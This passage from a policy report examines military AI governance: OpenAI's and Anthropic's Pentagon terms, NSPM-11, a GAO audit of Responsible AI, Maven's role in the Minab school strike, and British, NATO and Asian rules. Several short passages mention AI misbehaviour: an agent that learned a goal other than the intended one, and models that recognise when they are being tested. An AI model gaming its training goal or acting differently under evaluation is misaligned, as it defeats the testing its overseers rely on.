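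OpenAI relies more on technical measures, though it describes them without quoting any contract language. The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud. OpenAI argues that they therefore cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model on board. OpenAI also runs the safety software, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses, and cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers take part in the work.

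This is a real obstacle to putting a model inside a missile, particularly where an enemy can jam the missile's connection. It does less to prevent a model in a data centre from choosing targets and sending them to drones. OpenAI's classifiers might detect that use if they have access to enough of the surrounding system. Anthropic had no comparable way to observe what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov.

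OpenAI therefore accepted broader legal permission but kept more technical control. That control is hard to reconcile with Michael's complaint that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights", since OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety software and can update it. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, or cared mainly about legal permission. OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all developers.

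### NSPM-11 and the conduct of suppliers

In June, Trump settled part of the dispute in the Pentagon's favour by making a general policy against remote off switches. NSPM-11 requires agencies to use contract clauses "or other means" to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, disable it, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

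The rule may restrict OpenAI's arrangement more than Anthropic's. Anthropic can't switch off a fixed copy of Claude on a Pentagon system, but a company that runs a model in the cloud and updates its safety filters can block particular requests. If the terms OpenAI described in March still apply, the Pentagon would have to decide whether such a filter can "prevent use". It could approve the filters in advance, but the White House text is unclear about whether approval excuses only modifications or every kind of interference.

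NSPM-11 also orders the Pentagon and other agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The order also applies to subcontractors. An agency may allow exceptions of up to a year for purposes including testing, operational need and sharing intelligence on threats. It must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's four pillars to become contract requirements.

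Trump did not define a "pattern of conduct". A single refusal should not qualify, given the word "repeatedly", but a company that rejects the same term in three negotiations could be at risk. The provision could also promote safety, because the policies require AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. An agency could drop a company that kept supplying models without these qualities, though this would depend on whether agencies measure them.

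The memorandum does not expressly require suppliers to permit every lawful use, so it leaves open whether a company may exclude one use in advance while promising never to interfere with the rest. Hegseth's January order had already settled that question for Pentagon contracts, and NSPM-11 gives suppliers another reason not to challenge the order.

### What can a contract achieve?

A contract can turn a technical concern into a binding duty much faster than a new directive can. It can also cover tools that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Anthropic's policy, for example, restricted uses of Claude whether or not the Pentagon classed the surrounding system as a weapon. On the four-level scale, OpenAI's testing clause is at the second level, because it repeats an existing duty and gives another party a reason to enforce it. OpenAI's classifiers could bring the ban on certain uses to the fourth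 level, checking in practice, but outsiders cannot see the classifiers' results.

A company cannot enforce a limit if it does not know what its customer is doing. Secrecy often keeps suppliers of military technology from knowing, and Anthropic's position before the dispute was an extreme example. OpenAI can watch more closely, but its published remedy for a violation is to terminate the contract, which would cost it revenue and could lead to a dispute like Anthropic's. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, other suppliers have reason to raise their doubts quietly or not at all.

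A limit in one company's contract also does not bind its competitors. Suppose four companies can supply a suitable model, and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing a particular use. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the Pentagon would have about a 59% chance of finding a willing supplier. Competition for contracts probably makes each company less willing to refuse. NSPM-11 also lets agencies adapt open-source models, whose developers may have no continuing role. A safety limit that must apply whichever company wins the contract needs to be in a statute or a Pentagon rule.

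Contracts are better suited to getting information from developers. A clause could require a supplier to disclose known failure modes and test results, and to report new faults within a few days. This would respect the chain of command because the Pentagon would still decide what to do with the system, and the official who approved it could not later claim ignorance of the disclosed problems. The clause would complement Apollo Research's proposal to write acceptable failure rates into prototype agreements. Neither OpenAI's published contract language nor NSPM-11 includes this kind of disclosure requirement.

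## Do military AI projects follow the safety guidance?

Outsiders cannot see most military AI contracts or test results, so they depend on auditors to learn whether project teams follow the safety guidance. GAO, Congress's audit agency, published the most detailed audit, GAO-27-107837, on 14 October 2026. GAO spent two years reviewing how the Pentagon implements and oversees Responsible AI, in response to a request in a Senate report on the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2025.

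### The survey of ten projects

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal with defence intelligence, satellite imagery and weapons of mass destruction. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The ten projects are not a statistical sample, and GAO warned against generalising from them.

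Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that some uses of AI received closer oversight than others.

| What GAO asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in operations | Six offices had identified some; four had not |
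| Requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | Four officials said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after fielding | Seven said yes; three did not know |
| Steps to apply the tenet on governance | All ten had taken at least one |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had created them or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

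The six offices that identified risks are probably doing better than the four that did not, because the guidance asks offices to identify risks. Any target-recognition program or AI agent can fail somehow, so an office that has found no risks either has not looked hard or has not got far enough to look. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage.

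The answers about requirements are the most troubling, because contractors build to the requirements and testers check the result against them. In 2021, Hicks wanted Responsible AI included in all applicable requirements. Four years later, four of these ten projects had no requirements that matched the tenets. Their requirements were not necessarily bad, since a team could require a low error rate in snow without having read the tenets. That requirement would make a project safer than one that only repeated the word "reliable".

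Monitoring after fielding is the main way to notice distribution shift that testers did not foresee. For a young project, "don't know" may be an honest answer about monitoring, but monitoring is easier to design in early. It requires the software to record its outputs and someone to find out later which were right.

Two of the components described obstacles that willingness to follow the guidance would not remove. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where much of the riskiest work presumably takes place. The Air Force said its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics. This makes it hard for a project team to document the models' limits.

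### How much the survey can show

The ten projects are under 3% of the 378 that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all projects, at 95% confidence. The answers are also self-reported, and the seven officials who said that monitoring would happen were describing plans rather than measured results.

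The guidance was also weaker than an order, so an official whose project ignored a tenet had not necessarily broken a rule. Czyz told NPR that the tenets came in a memo and not "a department instruction", although the Pentagon had signalled that its components should implement them. NPR reported that most of the respondents had taken "at least initial steps" to do so.

EconoTimes reports that the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, about five months before Hegseth issued his strategy telling the Pentagon to put speed first. The strategy therefore cannot have caused the gaps that officials described in the survey. GAO updated its descriptions of the projects to March 2026, but whether the gaps have since grown or closed is unknown.

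The audit moves Responsible AI partway to the fourth level of the four-level scale, which is checking in practice. Auditors asked about real projects and published unflattering results. But the results reflect poorly on the Pentagon as a whole, and nothing in them requires a project that gave poor answers to stop.

### Three people for 378 projects

GAO's findings about the organisation are firmer than the survey results because they come from the CDAO's own records and officials. The Responsible AI Working Council, which brings the services and agencies together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including other safety work such as the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk management.

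Four components told GAO that, during the gap in council meetings, they ran into problems that collaboration could have eased. Bot Mutiny adds that the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 Pathway, and that the Air Force struggled to learn other components' practices while building its own oversight system. Most of the survey took place during this gap, so the answers may reflect a low point for the guidance. The council has since met again, but without a charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

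A 2023 memo authorised ten posts in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled, and officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the other seven during a restructuring. The 378 reported projects worked out at 126 for each member of staff, compared with about 38 if all ten posts were filled. The officials also told GAO that the real number of projects was probably higher, according to EconoTimes.

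The ratio overstates the problem in one respect, because the Pathway leaves most of the work to the services and agencies, so the division does not approve each project. But the services and agencies still need someone to ask for advice, and survey respondents said that better access to expertise would help them apply the guidance.

The restructuring began in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. According to GAO, the CDAO had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. The move could bring safety work closer to the laboratories with expertise in it. It also puts one more official between the Responsible AI staff and the Deputy Secretary, who can settle a dispute with a military service.

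Other parts of the CDAO have taken on some related work. Its Policy Branch compares AI projects with existing Pentagon policy to find gaps, risks and problems with safety or performance. Another branch plans to collect and share lessons from the use of Responsible AI tools. Both efforts were at least partly still plans when GAO described them, so they do not yet replace the empty posts.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. It had done neither by 22 October, though eight days is too short a time to judge. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. GAO might want an order from Congress because of what it found in the earlier audits.

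### What earlier audits changed

GAO and the Pentagon's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, had examined related problems four times since 2022. One report was the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's ...* (2024), which dealt with AI strategy and policy. The most recent was GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The table counts only recommendations to the Pentagon and gives the date of the latest recorded status.

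| Audit | Recommendations | Closed | Not closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO on strategy and inventory, March 2022 | 7 | 6 | 1, on roles and responsibilities (August 2025) |
| GAO on the AI workforce, December 2023 | 3 | 0 | 2 open, 1 partly addressed (September 2025) |
| Inspector General on AI governance, November 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1, on overdue policy (November 2024) |
| GAO on lessons from buying AI, April 2026 | 1 | 0 | 1, which the Pentagon accepted (April 2026) |
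| GAO on Responsible AI, October 2026 | 2 | 0 | 2 (October 2026) |

All seven recommendations were closed mainly on the basis of documents. For the 2022 audit, GAO accepted a new AI strategy, guidance on carrying it out, two roadmaps and a memo on terminology. The Inspector General closed a recommendation after receiving an approved implementation plan. The closures were fair because the recommendations had asked for plans and guidance, but a closed recommendation is poor evidence that the underlying problem is gone.

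In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects left out classified work, and recommended a roadmap for completing it. GAO closed that recommendation when the Pentagon produced a roadmap, but in 2026 the CDAO was still looking for missing projects.

The CDAO issued a memo on common AI terms in September 2023, which satisfied a recommendation in GAO's 2022 audit. But GAO found in its workforce audit that the Pentagon's later personnel plans still used inconsistent terms, such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent". The Pentagon also supplied a roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI, but later dropped the platform. GAO closed that recommendation too, because the Pentagon had adopted alternatives.

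The Pentagon has been slower to act on recommendations about its workforce. GAO reported in December 2023 that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. In August 2024 the Pentagon promised to label AI jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish. It had sent GAO nothing further by September 2025. Until the Pentagon can identify its AI specialists, it will have trouble showing that enough of them work on safety.

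The Pentagon also has not settled who is responsible for what. The Deputy Secretary had ordered a directive setting out the CDAO's powers by 1 June 2022. Two years later it was still a draft, and officials told the Inspector General that the lack of policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's role. They blamed the delay on the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff to publish policies. The Pentagon issued the directive, which serves as the CDAO's charter, in November 2024, 29 months late. Nine months later, it moved the office and ordered an update to the charter.

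The Inspector General had also planned to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI, but put that aside because the problems with strategy and policy needed attention first. GAO's April 2026 audit partly addressed this topic by reviewing 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies, including four purchases by the Pentagon. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from these purchases, because their policies did not require it. A project team could therefore sign a contract with weak testing terms even after another team had learned that those terms needed to be stronger.

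GAO found that officials across the agencies had trouble getting technical experts, testing systems early and evaluating them continuously. It also warned about AI that suppliers add to products without the government requesting it. Agencies get these features quickly, but they face a greater risk of "model drift", GAO's term for reliability that falls over time, if their contracts lack terms written for AI.

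This audit covered Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project. Its officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency were unsure what rights to data and intellectual property they needed from suppliers. They held a two-day meeting on the subject and afterwards still wanted more training. They aimed to keep future contracts competitive, but the same rights can determine whether an independent tester may examine a model.

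### Maven in the Iran campaign

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to find objects in images and video. By 2026 the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, was combining satellite, drone, radar and intelligence data to identify possible targets. US Central Command used it in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, confirmed in March that the command was using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to make decisions faster. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a July commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American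 strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from displaying a target on a map to proposing it.

On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

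Most of what is known about the cause of the strike comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation at length. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, and its headline overstates the findings, which cite old intelligence and staff cuts as well as AI.

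The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. American databases still listed the site as military, although walls had separated the school from the base by 2017 and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

Hegseth had ordered cuts of about 90% to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. Staff using Maven did hours of work on target lists in minutes. Some of them reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

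If this account is right, the failure resembles distribution shift, because the data no longer matched the world. But a better image detector might not have helped, since a program can process an outdated record perfectly and still send a missile to a school. The more direct fault was that people relied on a check that the software did not perform. The National Academies committee had warned in 2023 about small mismatches of this kind between people and machines that share a task.

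Such mismatches do more harm when a force strikes faster. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 listed targets are civilian sites and that the software adds no errors. A force that strikes 100 targets a day and catches 80% of the bad entries will hit one civilian site every ten days. If it strikes 1,000 a day and has time to catch only 40%, it will hit three a day, or 30 times as many.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The first point is reasonable as a description of a contract, but it means that the customer had to ask for the missing check. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools to include features that would prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. GAO found the same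 weakness in the four projects without matching requirements, though its survey does not show that Maven was one of them.

The strike might have happened even without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Lewis said that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error if it merely copies how people already work.

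| Question about Minab | Evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did an American missile hit the school? | American officials have told several news organisations so, and a preliminary assessment reportedly agreed; the Pentagon has published no findings |
| Did Maven recommend the site? | Bloomberg reported that it did; the Pentagon has not confirmed it |
| Did a person make the final decision? | David Petraeus, a retired general, believes so; no official account is public |
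| Did a trained model misjudge the site, or did the software only pass on an old record? | Unknown |
| Did a language model such as Claude, which Central Command used through Maven, play any part in this strike? | Unknown |
| How long did anyone spend checking the target? | Unknown |

### Has any guidance changed?

The Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike could answer several of these questions. An investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported on 13 July that lawmakers had demanded the findings, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

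In October, Bloomberg reported that the Minab school report had been nearly finished for months, but that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed the story, and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the decision. The Pentagon had not released the findings as of 26 November.

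The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, none of them serving officials, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

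Steven Feldstein, the Carnegie witness, later told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and that a design flaw can have outsized effects because the software does so much of the combining of that intelligence. Lewis was less concerned with whether a person or a machine decides than with whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Reviewing the intelligence and checking the results would both need time and staff, which Central Command's civilian-harm team had lost.

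No public Pentagon document appears to link a change in AI guidance to Minab. In March, within weeks of the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. In June, NSPM-11 set new goals for reliable AI, but its timing does not show that the strike influenced it. In July, the Foreign Policy In Focus commentary argued that no rule required a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave civilian harm.

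The clearest change after the strike was to the Maven software. Erfan reports that Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This addresses the gap that investigators described and may prevent similar errors. But old records can agree with one another and still be wrong, and neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published how often the new check catches wrong records.

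## How have other militaries and alliances treated the same concerns?

In Britain, a targeting tool like Maven would come under the same AI rules as an armed drone. The Ministry of Defence regulates AI whether it is part of a weapon, a planning tool or a personnel system, while the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. Other governments have published less detail, and China has published almost nothing that binds its armed forces. The cases can be compared by which technical concerns the documents name, what they require, and who checks compliance.

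### Britain's 2022 policy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) lists six challenges of adopting AI. One is that systems may behave unpredictably, "particularly in new or complex environments", which covers distribution shift. Another, "unintended consequences and incentives", is about the side effects of AI on people and other systems, though the name may suggest specification gaming. The ministry also warned that some systems are hard to test and certify because nobody can easily interpret how they learn and decide.

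Britain's policy sets out five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Under the reliability principle, AI must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Britain included robustness two years after the Pentagon dropped the word from its own reliability principle.

The UK Ministry of Defence consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months. It also set up an ethics panel to advise the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. The panel cannot make decisions, and by June 2022 it had played no part in the ministry's policies on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety. Some safety researchers had more influence on the wider Defence AI Strategy, published that month. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, commented on drafts and welcomed the ministry's commitment to consider "extreme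 and even existential risks". In 2017, JASON had told the Pentagon that claims of an existential threat seemed uninformed.

Britain said in 2022 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Compared with American policy, this is less strict than it sounds, because the defence ministry accepts that a person can exercise control by setting a system's limits in advance. It gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the defences may have to fire faster than a human can react.

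### What JSP 936 requires

The principles became working rules in November 2024, when the UK Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the first part of Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. It covers software that recognises objects, develops courses of action, allocates tasks or plans logistics. Common office tools are exempt when the risk from their output is low.

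Many of the rules depend on a system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which engineers designed it to work.

| Concern | What JSP 936 says | Level of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Teams must define the domain, test across it and at its edges, show safe behaviour outside it, and monitor whether the system is still within it | Second |
| Adversarial examples and poisoned data | Teams must analyse both threats, add safeguards and report remaining weaknesses to whoever owns the risk | Second |
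| Opacity | Teams must work out how much each group of people needs to understand | Second |
| Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation | Neither appears by name, but teams must show that training meets the intent of a requirement | Second, indirectly |
| Evaluation awareness | It does not appear, but teams must analyse differences between the test environment and the real one | None by name |

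In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but a learned behaviour has no such code. The ministry's rule about intent therefore requires teams to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. For the agent that learned to run to one spot instead of collecting a coin, this rule might have led someone to notice that the coin never moved in training. But an engineer would have to think of the problem first, because JSP 936 doesn't describe it.

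The rule about test environments could cover evaluation awareness in the same way. If a model can tell that it is being tested, the test differs from real use. A team that looked only for differences in hardware and sensor inputs, the examples JSP 936 gives, would miss this difference.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), a paper by AI researchers, argues that neither Directive 3000.09 nor Britain's 2024 guidance, JSP 936, specifies how its principles apply to modern weapons that adapt. JSP 936 does address change by requiring teams to test old behaviours as well as new ones after an update, in case the system has lost an ability. But the teams choose the tests themselves, so the criticism is fair with regard to method.

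### Approval, acceptable risk and stopping

JSP 936 requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of every project and again after any material change. The result determines who must approve the project.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | Central bodies of the ministry, such as its investment approvals committee |
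| Moderate or minor | The service or other large organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

The rating is based on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. If a recognition tool mislabels 4% of vehicles and a human check is supposed to catch nine in ten of those errors, the residual error rate is 0.4%. If hurried staff catch only half, the true rate is 2%, five times the figure behind the rating. A project team that overestimates its safeguards can therefore avoid review by the senior officials most likely to question them.

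The ministry sets no general maximum error rate. Each project must define performance targets and meet them with a level of confidence that matches the risk. If AI replaces people or older software, a team may use the principle "globally at least equivalent", which suggests comparing overall performance. Suppose analysts mislabel 2% of vehicles whatever the weather, while a tool mislabels 1% in ordinary weather and 20% in snow. If it snows on 5% of days, the tool's overall error rate is 1.95% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%), which is better than the analysts' rate even though the tool is ten times worse in snow. The required testing at the edges of the domain should reveal this, but JSP 936 does not specify whether the tool would then fail.

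The ministry's rules on stopping are clearer than any Pentagon-wide AI rules now in force. Teams must halt development or use when ethical risks are unacceptable, and must withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until officials at the right level have reviewed it. If the assurance process leaves too much uncertainty, the ministry "must not" adopt AI for that purpose. Biden's 2024 framework contained a similar condition, which Trump rescinded.

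JSP 936 also allows broad exceptions. A team that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if it assesses and manages the added risk. In a cover note, the ministry calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished.

### Who checks in Britain?

Each large defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Its board must send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Large or ethically risky projects should have an ethics manager and an independent means of checking, but neither is required.

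The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is the first public account of this system. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the ministry's police, had appointed senior officers within a year. The ministry said its work on responsible AI was at a "formative stage". The biggest difficulty in all the statements was a shortage of qualified specialists, though over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics.

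The senior officers are responsible for having suitable procedures in place, but they do not test or certify systems. Delivery teams and technical experts assess the systems. The ministry concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but it did not publish how many systems were assessed, how many failed or how many were stopped. GAO's survey of American projects had limits, but it did count the projects that had not identified risks. There appears to be no comparable public audit of British projects.

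Parliament has not filled the gap, because neither of its inquiries could measure compliance with JSP 936. The House of Lords completed its inquiry into AI in weapons before JSP 936 came out, and the government replied in February 2024. In a debate that April, a speaker for the inquiry said witnesses had found the ministry's procurement weak on software and data, according to Parallel Parliament (2024), a website that republishes proceedings. The Commons Defence Committee reported in January 2025, two months after JSP 936 appeared. Emma Lewell-Buck, a member of the committee, told the House that its report did not focus on ethics because the Lords had already covered ethics and safety (Parallel Parliament, *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence*, 2025).

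Outside researchers have mostly examined the text of the UK's JSP 936 directive. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who reviewed the requirements and found eight areas of difficulty, including deciding when evidence is adequate. The paper is useful for anticipating what teams will struggle with, but it doesn't show how many have failed.

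Contracts are another weak point. A minister told Parliament in October 2025 that AI the ministry buys must meet the same standards as AI it develops, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that contracts do not yet include the duty to monitor performance. The ministry's senior officers also reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms.

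The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires documents produced with AI to be labelled, but even this simple rule is hard to check. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry keeps no central record of AI use in these documents and leaves individual staff to verify the AI's output. Staff may still be labelling their documents, but the ministry cannot count how many policies were written with AI's help.

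### Britain's turn towards speed

In June 2026, Defence Secretary John Healey and other leaders told staff to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) sets up a taskforce whose four priorities include automated planning and drone swarms. It aims to provide frontier models "as soon as possible" at every level of classification. Unlike Hegseth, the British leaders set no 30-day deadline and did not say that slowness was riskier than imperfect alignment.

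They also promised to explore, with the AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". That goal is probably too ambitious, since good results on one task are weak evidence of good results on another. But the institute's staff have studied evaluation awareness, so the joint work could bring that concern into British military testing.

The Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, shows the same pressure. The UK Defence Journal reports that one of the project's principles is that assurance, law, ethics and security must "accelerate tempo, not constrain it". *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, criticises this principle and recommends strong safeguards as targeting gets faster. The criticism is right, because a check that is not allowed to slow a project cannot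 stop a faulty one.

*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and more transparency. JSP 936 already makes testing compulsory, but the Ministry of Defence wrote that rule and can change it, whereas a statute would be harder to weaken. Cole and Wilkinson also describe an August agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. This could reduce distribution shift if British forces expect to fight in similar conditions, but the data will be less representative of a war at sea.

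### NATO's principles and its unfinished standard

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Like the Pentagon's, its reliability principle calls for well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life. But NATO kept the word "robustness" from the Defense Innovation Board's version, which the Pentagon had dropped. NATO also warned in its strategy that opponents would try to manipulate or sabotage AI.

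In July 2024 NATO revised its AI strategy to take account of generative AI. The revision calls for an alliance-wide network of facilities for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. Without such a network, each of the 32 members could end up testing the same product separately or relying on tests it has never seen.

A common certification standard would help even more. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on one in February 2023 and planned to finish by the end of that year. The British Ministry of Defence still described the standard as under development in JSP 936, published in November 2024. It is unclear whether the board has finished it since.

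Without a standard, each member has to judge its allies' systems for itself. Under JSP 936, a senior British officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, before the standard was finished and six months after setting out what it needed. It may have tested the system well, but it does not appear to have published the results. NATO's principles put reliability and robustness at the first level of uptake, and only national rules or a finished standard could move them past that level.

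### India, Japan and Australia

India focuses on evaluating the AI system itself. In October 2024 the head of its armed forces, General Anil Chauhan, launched a framework called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy, and they do not include human control. The framework gives developers and evaluators criteria to apply according to risk, but it is unclear from the public announcement whether a poor result can stop a project.

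Japan concentrates on the early stages of development. The Defense Ministry's June 2025 guidelines sort equipment into high and low risk by how much the AI influences destructive power. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review, which covers human involvement, and a technical review, which covers reliability and safety. Reviewing a design early is cheaper than correcting a finished weapon. But the sorting rule could classify a harmful system as low risk because it has little influence on destructive power, such as a logistics planner that sends ammunition to the wrong island.

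The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) take a third approach, based on legal compliance and individual accountability for decisions made with AI. Commanders who are accountable for these decisions have a reason to ask for test results, but accountability doesn't specify which tests engineers should run.

### China's official positions

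China's best-known statements on military AI are diplomatic papers addressed to other governments. In a December 2021 position paper, China called for safer, more reliable and more controllable AI technology. It also said weapons should stay under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. These points cover the same subjects as the Pentagon's "reliable" and "governable" principles, but the paper gives no method of testing.

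In 2022 China gave UN negotiators a definition of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons with five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The last is closest to researchers' worries about learned goals. But if a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, one that misidentifies half its targets would not count if someone could switch it off.

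These papers do not show what Chinese officers must do. The armed forces have binding rules on equipment testing, which took effect in February 2022, but the government announced them only in outline, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contain anything specific to AI. In China's public documents, reliability has reached the first level of the four-level scale. Whether it has reached a higher level is unknown.

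### What Chinese defence researchers write

Chinese military journals are more candid. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on AI and warfare for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers doubted that current systems were trustworthy or explainable enough for war. They also described problems with military data, sensors, communications, cybersecurity, and testing and evaluation. Many thought China was behind the United States.

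Specialists in both countries therefore worry about opacity, weak data and vulnerability to attack. This is evidence that Chinese experts care about AI reliability. It is weaker evidence about policy, because journal authors do not approve weapons, and researchers seeking money for better sensors or data have a reason to emphasise the obstacles. A sample of published articles also leaves out classified work, which may contain franker criticism or better solutions.

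Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's open Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT. They trained it on 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small number for this purpose, and said it outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4. They did not say how they measured performance or whether the army used the tool.

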